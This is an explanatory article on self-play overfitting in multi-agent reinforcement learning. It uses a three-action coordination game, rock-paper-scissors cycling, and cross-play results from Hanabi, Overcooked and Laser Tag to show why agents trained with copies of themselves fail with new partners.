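# Self-play overfitting in multi-agent reinforcement learning

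## What does it mean for an agent to overfit to itself?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to increase that reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and the reward for an action depends on what the others do. Training therefore requires other agents, and copies of the agent being trained are the easiest to obtain. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play overfitting occurs when an agent gets good at playing with those copies but the skill does not carry over to other partners or opponents.

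Self-play's success makes this failure easy to overlook. It has helped produce superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but in the two-player versions of those games one player's gain is the other's loss, which isn't true of cooperative games.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions from what it has observed. The return is the reward it collects over one play of the game, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Training begins from random numbers that a seed determines, so running the same code with two seeds gives two independent agents. Cross-play pairs agents from separate runs, which did not train together. In a game with two different roles, one run trains a policy for each role, and researchers still call it self-play when those two partners play each other.

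The best response to a given policy is the policy that scores highest with or against it. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing alone. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that self-play, if it converges, converges to a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee holds only while the other players' policies stay fixed, so it does not cover a player from one equilibrium who is paired with a player from another.

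*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) classifies games by how the players' rewards relate. In a common-payoff game, everyone receives the same reward. In a zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero. General-sum games place no restriction on the rewards and include mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In one of Murphy's examples, a couple chooses between the opera and a football match. Each prefers a different outing, but both would rather go together than alone, so either shared outing is an equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma is also general-sum, but in its only equilibrium both prisoners betray each other and serve three years instead of the one year they would serve if both stayed silent. Self-play that converges to this equilibrium produces a bad result but not an overfitted one, because every independent run converges to the same policy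 and scores the same with any other run's agent.

### The three-action game

A private equilibrium can arise even in a very simple game. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use a game small enough to check by hand. Two players simultaneously choose one of three actions each, and both receive the same payoff, which depends on the pair of actions chosen.

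| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Play 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Play 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A run of self-play that maximises its own score ends with both partners on action 1 or both on action 2. Either way it scores 2, the most the game offers. If a player from a run that settled on action 1 is paired with a player from a run that settled on action 2, they score −2, the worst result in the table. Swapping the two action labels leaves the table unchanged, so a large set of independent runs should split about evenly between the actions. About half the pairings then match and half clash, for an average of about 0. When a small set of runs splits evenly, the average is lower because no run is paired with itself. For example, four runs, two on each action, form six pairs, of which two score 2 and four score −2, for an average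 of about −0.67.

Runs that settle on action 3 score 1 with any partner, because every entry in the third row and third column of the payoff matrix is 1. These runs have the lowest self-play score but the highest score with partners they did not train with.

No agent here has made a mistake by the standard it trained on. If the partner plays action 1, action 1 earns 2, action 3 earns 1 and action 2 earns −2, so action 1 is the best response. Every action earns 1 against action 3, so action 3 is also a best response to itself, though only in a tie. All three matched pairs are therefore equilibria, and being a best response to oneself (which a self-edge in a best-response graph records) does not distinguish a habit that works only with a copy of the agent from one that also works with other partners.

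A convention is an arbitrary agreement about what an action means, useful only to agents that share it. It can be worth following when enough partners do share it. Suppose a fraction p of strangers play action 1 and the rest play action 2. Action 1 then earns an average of 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2, which beats the safe payoff of 1 when p exceeds three quarters. If nearly everybody plays action 1, an agent should play it too, just as a driver should keep to the side of the road the country uses. But each self-play run produces an agent that acts as though p were 1, because it has met only partners for whom that was true.

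The toy game represents the real problem well in most respects, but the even split depends on the training method as well as the game. If the code breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered action, every seed might land on action 1. Cross-play between seeds would then score 2 and the failure would seem to disappear, but it would return when the agent met a partner trained with someone else's code.

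### Two failures under one name

The three-action game illustrates the cooperative failure, in which an agent cannot work with strangers. The same pattern turns up wherever a game contains interchangeable options. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a game in which two players must pick the same one of five cards, and self-play agents can settle on always choosing "red" or always choosing "left". Each rule works perfectly when both players follow it, but an agent that uses one can fail to match an agent that uses the other.

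The meaning of "unfamiliar partner" varies. Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with an unfamiliar partner without joint practice, and the partner is usually an agent that the same algorithm produced in another run. Ad-hoc teamplay is the broader ability to work with unfamiliar teammates of any sort. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) draws this distinction, which matters when reading results because an agent may cooperate well with agents trained from other seeds and still confuse a human partner.

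Incompatible conventions can also arise without self-play. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 wrote code to play Hint Guess, a game in which one player picks a card to hint at another card. The model's rule sorted the distinct cards in the hinter's hand, took the hinted card's position in that list, and used modular arithmetic to turn the position into a guess. The rule is consistent, but a second agent writing its own code is unlikely to arrive at it, so cross-play breaks down. The model devised this convention by reasoning about the game, whereas "overfitting to itself" better describes a convention that an agent settled on by training against its own copies.

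In competitive games, the phrase instead means that the agent keeps a weakness that its copies never exploit but other opponents can. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock draws every round against its copy but loses every round to an opponent that always plays paper. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action at random with probability 1/3. Murphy measures the weakness by exploitability, the amount that a best-responding opponent gains against a policy, averaged over the two seats. If a win is worth 1, exploitability is 1 for the agent that always plays rock and 0 for the random mixture.

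In a cooperative game, the self-play score is high and misleading. In a symmetric zero-sum game it is useless, because one copy wins whatever the other loses, so every policy averages exactly zero against an identical copy, however well it plays.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) observe in *The Hanabi Challenge* that equilibria in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, meaning the players can use strategies from different equilibria without changing either player's payoff. An agent that reaches any equilibrium of such a game is therefore guaranteed a minimum payoff against any opponent, so the competitive failure shows that the agent has not finished training to an equilibrium. The cooperative failure persists even with perfect training. In the three-action game, both conventions are optimal equilibria, but two agents that follow different conventions score −2.

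Strangers also make mistakes, which can help a competitive agent but hurt a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples. In a zero-sum game, the agent chooses the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the human opponent errs. In a common-payoff game, the agent counts on the human to help reach the best joint result, worth 8, but the human errs and both get 1, the lowest payoff available. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about why self-play programs have beaten human experts despite never having trained with humans. The hypothesis seems right if the competitive agent knows how to respond to unexpected moves, but an agent that has never seen such a move may respond badly and fail to benefit from the mistake.

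Either problem can occur in mixed-motive games. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) distinguished the two early on in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, when they discussed double oracle, an algorithm that repeatedly adds a best response to the current equilibrium. They argued that its responses overfit to one particular equilibrium in general-sum games, while in zero-sum games they fail to generalise to situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches.

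### How this differs from overfitting to a training set

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples that do not hold in new examples. The training examples come from outside the model and do not change as it learns. The usual test for overfitting is performance on held-out examples from the same source, and the usual remedies are more data or a simpler model.

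With several agents, the source of an agent's training data changes as they learn. Murphy describes the environment from one agent's perspective, where the probability of moving from one state to another is the probability under the game's rules, averaged over the other agents' possible actions. The other agents' policies are therefore part of the environment that the agent learns about. In self-play, those policies are the agent's own or those of the partner that learned beside it, so a change in the agent's behaviour changes the data it learns from next. For example, an agent that slightly favours action 1 trains with partners that also favour action 1.

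The usual remedies for overfitting therefore help much less. More training may change nothing, since a run that has settled on action 1 can play another billion games with its copy and score 2 in every one. Standard held-out tests do not reveal the problem, because new deals of the cards with the same partner only confirm that the pair plays well. A simpler model does not help either, because "always play action 1" is already about as simple as a policy can be and contains no memorised noise to remove.

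In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues warned that when agents learn separately, each treating the others as part of its environment, their policies can overfit to the other agents' policies and then generalise poorly. They contrasted this with overfitting to the environment, such as memorising a particular maze. The two can occur independently. For example, an agent may handle every new maze with its old partner but fail in the old maze with a new one. The term "overfit" leaves open what the agent should generalise to. A test set normally represents a known population of examples, but an agent's new partners or opponents could be agents trained with other seeds or algorithms, people, or a determined adversary, and the agent can do well with one group and badly with another.

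### Three test games

Much of the evidence on cooperative agents comes from three games, each of which leaves room for conventions in a different place.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players in which you see every hand but your own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token (the team starts with eight) to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Three failed plays end the game with a score of 0. Otherwise the team scores a point per card on the stacks, up to 25, though some shuffles make 25 impossible. Some earlier research gave points for cards played before the third failure, so older scores are not always comparable with newer ones.

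Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good teams therefore use conventions that give their hints extra meaning. Carroll and colleagues cite trained agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. The hint gave true information about colour, but no human would have immediately understood that it also meant the card was playable. Researchers also use smaller versions of the game, such as those in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), whose decks have three colours and three ranks, or four of each.

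Carroll and colleagues built a simplified two-player version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks in a shared kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it for 20 points, as many times as they can. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still or interact with whatever it faces. The five standard kitchens pose different difficulties. In Cramped Room the cooks easily bump into each other; in Forced Coordination neither can complete a soup alone; in Counter Circuit it is quicker to pass onions across a counter than to carry them round. The conventions here concern movement and division of labour, such as who gives way in a corridor, and can form without signalling.

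Yokai is the newest of the three benchmarks. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto et al., 2026) adapts it from a cooperative card game in which players sort face-down cards into clusters of one colour. The original game has 16 cards in four colours, and a smaller version has nine cards in three colours. On each turn a player looks privately at two cards, moves one, and then either turns up a new hint card or places one on a card on the table. A hint card may show several colours, and a player may put it on a card of a colour it doesn't show, whereas Hanabi's rules require hints to be true. Players also have to keep track of cards as they move.

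Most of the points in Yokai come from stopping early. Before looking at any cards, a player may declare the game over. If the clusters are complete, each hint card still face down is worth 5 points, while a correctly placed hint is worth 1. If the clusters are incomplete, the team loses. A player who has seen only part of the layout must infer the rest from what the partner chose to move, and two agents that interpret the same move differently will stop at the wrong time. Ruhdorfer and colleagues introduced Yokai because the best methods had nearly eliminated the difference between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi. In Yokai, the same methods still score lower with partners from other training runs than with partners from their own.

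## Why does training against oneself produce such agents?

### The score that self-play maximises

Self-play trains a policy to raise its average return when it plays with a copy of itself or with its partner from the same run. The objective does not include returns with any other partner, so a convention that fails with all of them is not penalized as long as the copy or training partner shares it. Forkel and colleagues argue that standard algorithms do poorly in cross-play because nothing in the training restricts which of many conventions a run settles on.

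The three-action game is small enough that we can follow a training run by hand. Suppose both partners share a policy that plays actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Against such a partner, action 1 earns 2(0.6) − 2(0.1) + 0.3, or 1.3 on average. Action 2 earns −0.7, action 3 earns 1, and the policy as a whole earns 1.01. Gradient ascent changes a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest. Here it makes action 1 more likely and the other two less likely, because only action 1 earns more than the policy's average. The partner is a copy, so it also plays action 1 more often, which raises action 1's average score further. Once the probabilities reach 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15, action 1 earns 1.65. The run ends with both partners always playing action 1 and scoring 2.

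Suppose a second run starts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The arithmetic is the same with the labels swapped, so this run ends on action 2. The training steps that raised each run's self-play score from 1.01 to 2 also lowered the score the two runs' policies would get together from 0.01 to −2.

A run that starts with all three actions equally likely first moves towards action 3, which earns 1 while the others earn a third. Action 1 overtakes action 3 only when the partner plays it more than three times as often as action 2. But action 3 is not a peak of the self-play score. If both partners shift a small probability ε from action 3 to action 1, their score rises from 1 to 1 + ε², because they now occasionally play action 1 together and earn 2. Training can linger near the safe action for a long time, but there is always a way up from it, and every way up leads to a convention. (A large enough bonus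 for random play removes the split in this game.)

Hidden information creates many more openings for conventions, because it gives agents a reason to signal. In the Cat and Dog game, one of nine test problems in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, one player knows which pet is present and controls a light, and the other must name the pet. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" both achieve the maximum score of 10. Suppose a wrong guess scores −10, the two pets are equally common, and an untrained first player switches the light on for 55% of cats and 45% of dogs. When the light is on, guessing "cat" then averages 1 and guessing "dog" averages −1, so the second player gradually learns to guess "cat". The first player then scores better by switching the light on for cats, so it does so more often. If the initial bias had been reversed, the pair would have learned the opposite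 code. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) adopts the philosopher David Lewis's account of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem among alternatives. In self-play, the feedback between the two learners sustains the convention.

Self-play can even favour a private code over a signal that any partner can understand. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) includes kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. That cook can press a button that shows the partner the recipe but carries a points penalty, or signal without a penalty by leaving an ingredient on a counter. When the partner is a copy of the cook, the ingredient conveys just as much as the button, so self-play gives agents an incentive to stop using the button, even though only the button works with a stranger.

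Codes become useful to the agents when the hidden fact changes from game to game. If every game starts the same way and involves no chance, the agents can memorize one fixed sequence of moves and don't need to communicate, even if something is hidden.

### Situations that a well-matched pair never meets

An agent can also fail with a new partner when no convention is involved. It learns only from the situations that arise in its training games, and two copies that work well together soon encounter very few different situations. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), the agents adapt to one another in training, and a new partner then changes which sequences of play occur. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) observes that cooperative self-play, unlike zero-sum self-play, does not generate diverse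 experience. This makes sense because an opponent gains by steering the game towards whatever the agent handles badly, whereas a cooperative partner gains nothing by doing so.

Gessler and colleagues isolate the problem in what they call the Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and must press one of several buttons. Whichever button she presses, a numbered bulb lights up, and whether the number is odd or even reveals the pet. Bob sees the bulb, so he can identify the pet without any prior agreement with Alice. He scores 10 points for a right guess and −10 for a wrong one. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play, the agents succeeded with their own partners and failed with others. Each Bob had learned how to interpret only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob that trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly in every pairing.

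Something similar happens in Overcooked. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents Carroll and colleagues had put online in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. When a human player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly put down and picked up an onion, even though they had all the skills they needed to make the next soup.

Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the self-play/cross-play gap (the average score with an agent's own training partner minus the average score with agents from other runs) comes from situations like this. In each of the five standard kitchens, they trained ten agents from different seeds by ordinary self-play. They then trained ten more that began each practice game from a randomly chosen stored state. To collect these states, they had every pair of agents in this second group play together and saved every tenth state. They repeated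 the collection and practice ten times during training. Each agent practised only with a copy of itself, so the runs could not develop a shared convention by practising together. Both groups got the same amount of practice. The table gives average points over 500 games.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Stored starts: self-play | Stored starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
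| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the kitchens had almost no gap to begin with, probably because there are few good ways to play them. In the other three, cross-play improved a lot, and no pairing failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states, rather than incompatible conventions, causes most of the gap in Overcooked. That is clearly right for Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 points to 8. It is less clear for Counter Circuit, where the gap fell from 104 to 44, and for Coordination Ring, where it fell from 118 to 71. The change in the gap understates the improvement in Coordination Ring, though, because self-play scores rose too. Cross-play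 scores there more than doubled.

The test was also generous, because the stored states came from the same ten agents that later played together. Each agent had already practised in the kinds of situations its future partners create, and a partner from outside the group might create different ones. However, the remaining points are not necessarily due to conventions, because some runs may have trained badly and storing only every tenth state still leaves some situations out.

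Gessler and colleagues then built OvercookedV2, a version of the game where they expected coverage not to be enough. It limits how far the cooks can see and randomly draws a recipe that one cook must communicate to the other. In the simpler of the two kitchens with a recipe button, ordinary self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with agents from other runs (a wrong delivery can reduce the score). Agents trained from stored states scored 156 and −17. In another kitchen, which has no button and where the cooks learn only whether a delivery was right, training from stored states raised the scores from 145 and −81 to 161 and −55. Recordings show agents placing an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal. Agents paired with partners from other runs either stalled or repeatedly delivered the wrong dish.

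Results in one of the new kitchens were more like those in the old ones. Stored starts raised cross-play from 36 to 112, while self-play stayed at about 170. In this kitchen, the informed cook can reveal the recipe by putting the right ingredients into the pot. Because that action has a meaning of its own, a partner with wide enough experience can probably understand it without any prior agreement.

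### Going round in circles

In competitive self-play, each new agent can beat the previous one without being any harder to beat overall. Suppose each new agent in rock-paper-scissors is the best response to the one before. If the first plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. The fourth agent beats the third, but it loses to the second and draws with the first.

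Self-play can cycle even when an equilibrium strategy needs no randomness, so the cycling isn't fully explained by each agent playing a single action where the equilibrium requires a random mixture. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) shows this by adding a fourth action, water, to rock-paper-scissors. Water draws against everything, so always playing it is an equilibrium strategy. The sequence of agents can still go from rock to paper to scissors forever, because some action beats each of those, while water only draws.

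Averaging over the cycle doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In rock-paper-scissors, the average happens to be the correct mixture, one third each. In another of Schmid's examples, two players each choose A or B. The first player wins 1 from the second if both choose A, wins 4 if both choose B, and loses 2 if they differ. Under successive best responses, each player chooses A half of the time, but in equilibrium each chooses it two thirds of the time. Against an opponent who always plays A, the first player loses an average of 0.5 per game with the half-and-half mixture and breaks even with the equilibrium mixture.

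Cycling also occurs when agents learn gradually. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) used self-play to train an agent on ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, with a memory of the last three rounds. They saved 100 versions of the agent during training and had them all play one another. Each version tended to beat the one just before it and lose to the one just after it, as expected if training is working. Against versions from further away in training, however, wins and losses alternated. These win rates come from a single training run, which the researchers describe as representative of many. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the same tendency as an agent forgetting how to play against earlier versions of itself.

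Whether this happens depends on the game. Zhang and colleagues call a two-player zero-sum game transitive if, whenever policy A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C, and non-transitive otherwise. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play assumes transitivity, because it counts a win over the latest version as progress against all the earlier ones. They also prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins and losses balance out over all possible opponents. Few games are purely one or the other, so self-play will usually lead to some real progress and some cycling through strategies.

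Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *Pick Your Battles*, explain why the choice of opponent hardly matters when the cyclic part is absent. They call a game monotone if each agent v has a skill rating f(v) and the result of v against w depends only on the difference between their ratings:

φ(v, w) = σ(f(v) − f(w)),

where σ is an increasing function. The Elo system for rating chess players assumes this. The direction in which training against w pushes v is the gradient of the result:

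∇φ(v, w) = σ′(f(v) − f(w)) · ∇f(v).

The opponent affects the gradient only through the factor σ′, which is positive. Training against any opponent therefore moves v in the same direction, the one that raises its rating fastest, and the choice of opponent changes only the size of the gradient. Any change that improves v against one opponent improves it against all of them. If σ is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the gradient is largest when the players have equal ratings, and about 38 times larger than when their ratings are five units apart. A copy always has the same rating, so self-play is close to ideal in a monotone game.

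In rock-paper-scissors, training against an opponent who always plays the same move makes an agent worse against opponents who always play either of the other two. An agent's policy consists of its probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors, in that order. Against an opponent who always plays rock, its average score is the probability of paper minus that of scissors, so training pushes the policy in the direction (0, 1, −1). Training against paper pushes it in the direction (−1, 0, 1), and training against scissors in the direction (1, −1, 0). A step in any one of these directions lowers the agent's score against both of the other opponents. The three directions add up to zero, so training against an equal mixture of all three opponents doesn't push the policy in any direction.

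The proposition is about competitive games, and scores in a cooperative game don't come from differences in skill, but the same kind of conflict exists in cooperative games. In the three-action game, a partner that plays action 1 pushes the agent towards action 1, and a partner that plays action 2 pushes it towards action 2. Self-play trains the agent with only one of these partners.

### When reaching an equilibrium is enough

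Schmid gives the standard explanation of why equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games. Each game has a value, v, the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee however the second plays. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player can also hold the first to v. Any equilibrium strategy for the first player therefore earns at least v, and any equilibrium strategy for the second concedes at most v. If the two players' strategies come from different equilibria, both bounds still hold, so the first player earns exactly v, as if the two had trained together.

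For self-play to succeed in a zero-sum game, it is enough that all the equilibria have the same value and that players can freely combine strategies from different equilibria. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* attributes this success to zero-sum games having only one equilibrium, which isn't quite right, because they can have infinitely many.

Fixing overfitting in such a game therefore requires a training method that reaches an equilibrium. One such method is fictitious play, which trains each agent against the average of its opponent's past policies instead of the latest one. The agent's average policy converges to an equilibrium, although the number of steps required can grow exponentially. A player at equilibrium is safe but not necessarily good at exploiting mistakes. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move equally often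 only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

Self-play can produce exploitable agents even when both players see the whole game. Murphy states that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games of this kind, such as chess, but Schmid gives a small example in which successive best responses alternate forever, with one player highly exploitable at every step. Convergence requires each best response to be the best policy even in positions that the current opponent never reaches, and training against that opponent again gives the agent no experience of those positions.

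The argument fails in common-payoff games, because an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its player the equilibrium's score. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) defines a strategy's vulnerability as its score in training minus the worst score it could get with new players. In the three-action game, an agent that always plays action 1 scores 2 in training and −2 at worst, so its vulnerability is 4. An agent that always plays action 3 has a vulnerability of 0. A better optimiser would find the vulnerable policy more reliably.

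The difficulty also arises when agents' interests partly conflict. In Schmid's example, two drivers meet at a crossroads, and each can stop or go. It is an equilibrium for either driver to stop while the other goes. If each driver follows the equilibrium in which they go first, they crash.

### More than two players

With three or more players, the zero-sum property guarantees very little. As Schmid points out, any game becomes zero-sum if you add a player who makes no choices and absorbs the difference. In the three-action game, this extra player would get −4 when the other two both play action 1 or both play action 2, 4 when one plays action 1 and the other plays action 2, and −2 when either plays action 3. The payoffs then add up to zero, but the two active players still have the same problem with conventions.

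The problem also arises when all the players are active and have identical roles. A player in such a game might hope for at least an equal share, which means breaking even if the game is zero-sum. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) tests several variants of self-play on two small games of this kind, and none reliably achieves an equal share in the worst case. If a game has several equilibria, self-play can reach different ones from different starting points, and some of them lose to the other players' strategies. Playing an equilibrium can lose to those strategies even when it is the only one in the game.

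MacQueen and Wright ask which multiplayer games avoid this problem when agents train by self-play with regret-minimising algorithms. In the long run, these algorithms do at least as well as the best single fixed strategy would have done in hindsight. Outside two-player zero-sum games, however, they may lead players to correlate their choices instead of settling on independent strategies, as though a traffic light were telling each player when to go. In training, the players' shared history acts as the traffic light, and a newcomer doesn't have access to it.

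This difficulty does not arise in a constant-sum polymatrix game. In a polymatrix game, each pair of players plays a separate two-player game, each player uses the same strategy in all of their games, and a player's payoff is the sum of the results. The game is constant-sum if all the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. In such a game, the strategies that the players learn still form a Nash equilibrium when each player acts independently of the others.

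That still doesn't make a strategy safe against opponents it didn't train with. In MacQueen and Wright's game Offense-Defense, player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. An undefended attack moves β from the victim to the attacker, and if players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other and player 0 relaxes. Neither attacker gains by switching to player 0, because it would lose the β it won to the rival it had stopped attacking. Player 0 therefore learns to relax. If it then relaxes against two opponents who both attack it, it loses 2β.

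The missing condition, which MacQueen and Wright call subgame stability, is that in any equilibrium of the whole game, no player could gain more than a small amount γ in any of the two-player games by changing strategy there. The new opponents can then hurt a player only through the separate two-player games, by at most about γ in each, so they gain nothing extra by coordinating. With n players, the vulnerability is at most (n − 1)γ. In Offense-Defense, either attacker could gain β in its own game with player 0, so γ is β and the bound is 2β, which is exactly what player 0 can lose. If a game is not polymatrix but its payoffs are always within δ of those of a polymatrix game, the bound becomes (n − 1)γ + 2δ, provided that near-equilibria are also subgame stable.

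Few real games meet these conditions everywhere, but the conditions may need to hold only for the strategies that self-play produces. MacQueen and Wright describe a card game that has no polymatrix form until one removes the option of folding a good card, which no sensible player would do. They also tested three-player Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards and two rounds of betting, by training strategies from many random starting points. Among those strategies, the game was very close to a stable polymatrix game, with δ averaging 0.009 and γ averaging 0.004. These averages give a bound on vulnerability of about 0.026. The bounds were between 1.9 and 3.1 times the measured vulnerability.

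This narrower guarantee covers only opponents who also learned by self-play, not those who deliberately look for weaknesses. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that this guarantee explains why self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer Texas hold 'em, but the game is too large for them to check. When they repeated the test on a toy version of Hanabi, where self-play strategies are highly vulnerable, δ and γ were much larger.

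## How is the effect measured, and how large is it among cooperating agents?

Researchers measure self-play overfitting by testing agents with partners from other training runs. They train several pairs of agents with the same method but different random seeds, then have the first player from each run play with the second player from every run. The average scores form a cross-play matrix, with a row for each first player and a column for each second player. The diagonal holds the scores of pairs that trained together, and the other entries are the scores of pairs from different runs.

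Suppose four runs of the three-action game end with A and B on action 1, C on action 2 and D on action 3. Their matrix is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **C** | −2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **D** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If S is the number of runs and J(i, j) is the entry in row i and column j, then

average self-play = (1/S) · Σᵢ J(i, i)

average cross-play = 1/(S(S − 1)) · Σ J(i, j), summed over all i ≠ j

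gap = average self-play − average cross-play.

The diagonal of this matrix averages 1.75. The other twelve entries add up to 2, so average cross-play is about 0.17 and the gap is about 1.58. The matrix is symmetric because the two players have the same role. In a kitchen where the cooks start in different places, J(i, j) and J(j, i) can differ, and the average includes both.

The gap leaves out some of the information in the matrix, such as that A and B work together perfectly and that D scores no lower with strangers than in self-play. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses the matrix entries to group agents with similar habits. For each pair of runs, it divides the sum of their cross-play scores in both orders by the sum of their two self-play scores. The result is 1 for A and B, −1 for A and C, and 2/3 for A and D.

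A small gap is a good sign only if the scores are high. For example, an agent that plays random legal moves in Hanabi has no gap, because it scores about 0 with every partner, including a copy of itself.

### Joint-policy correlation in Laser Tag

In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues introduced this kind of matrix, which they called joint-policy correlation, to measure how badly independent learners overfit to each other. They trained pairs of agents on small grid worlds in which each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In Laser Tag, an agent that hits its opponent twice with a light beam scores a point and sends the opponent back to a starting position. The victim loses no points, so the players' combined score can vary even though the game isn't cooperative. Each entry in the matrix is that combined score, averaged over 100 games of 1,000 steps.

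Raw gaps are hard to compare between games with different scoring, so Lanctot and colleagues divided by the self-play score. If D is the average of the diagonal and O the average of the other entries, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D. (This only makes sense when scores can't be negative. In the three-action game it would exceed 1 whenever average cross-play fell below zero.)

The experiments compared independent learners with agents trained against mixtures of policies. In the second method, the level 0 policy plays at random, and each higher-level policy trains against a changing mixture of policies from its own level and below. The finished agent is a mixture of the policies from all the levels. The table gives results with ten levels.

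| Map | Independent: own partner | Independent: other runs | Loss | Mixtures: own partner | Mixtures: other runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Small 3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Small 4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

The published losses for Small 3 don't match the averages beside them, which imply losses of 61% and 13%, but the pattern is the same with either set of figures. Independent learners lost more on the larger maps, where they could see less of what was happening. Training against mixtures removed most of the loss while reducing self-play performance little or not at all.

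Fewer than ten levels gave most of the benefit. On Small 4, the loss was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five. Most of the benefit also remained when the researchers used only the top-level policy at test time instead of a mixture. The losses on the three maps were then 14.7%, 27% and 11.8%, still far below those of the independent learners.

In two other games on similar grids, the loss was close to zero even with independent learners, at 0.3% in a game about collecting apples and 2.2% in one where both agents had to reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these games don't require coordination. A low loss may therefore mean only that the game required little coordination.

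### Early results in Hanabi

Agents can learn far more incompatible conventions in Hanabi. Bard and colleagues trained an agent called ACHA in 50 independent two-player runs and paired the ten best agents with one another for 1,000 games per pairing. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) puts their scores at 20 to 22 out of 25 in self-play and 0 to 5 in cross-play. One agent used colour hints to mean that its partner could discard its fourth card, while another used the different colours to tell its partner which card to play.

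Part of this drop comes from the rule that three failed plays reduce the score to 0. Bard and colleagues found that this rule makes little difference in self-play but matters a good deal with unfamiliar partners, who misread hints and therefore play the wrong cards.

Hu and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for the game. They trained twelve agents, using four network designs with three seeds each. These agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 when paired with each other. Another twelve, which also had to predict during training whether each card was playable, averaged 24.09 in self-play and 17.65 with each other. The two groups scored almost the same in self-play, so nobody could have told from those scores alone that the first group played very poorly with unfamiliar partners.

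Self-play overfitting gets worse with more players. Forkel and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO, a standard method that improves each agent's policy by gradient steps, and gave them only a small bonus for random play.

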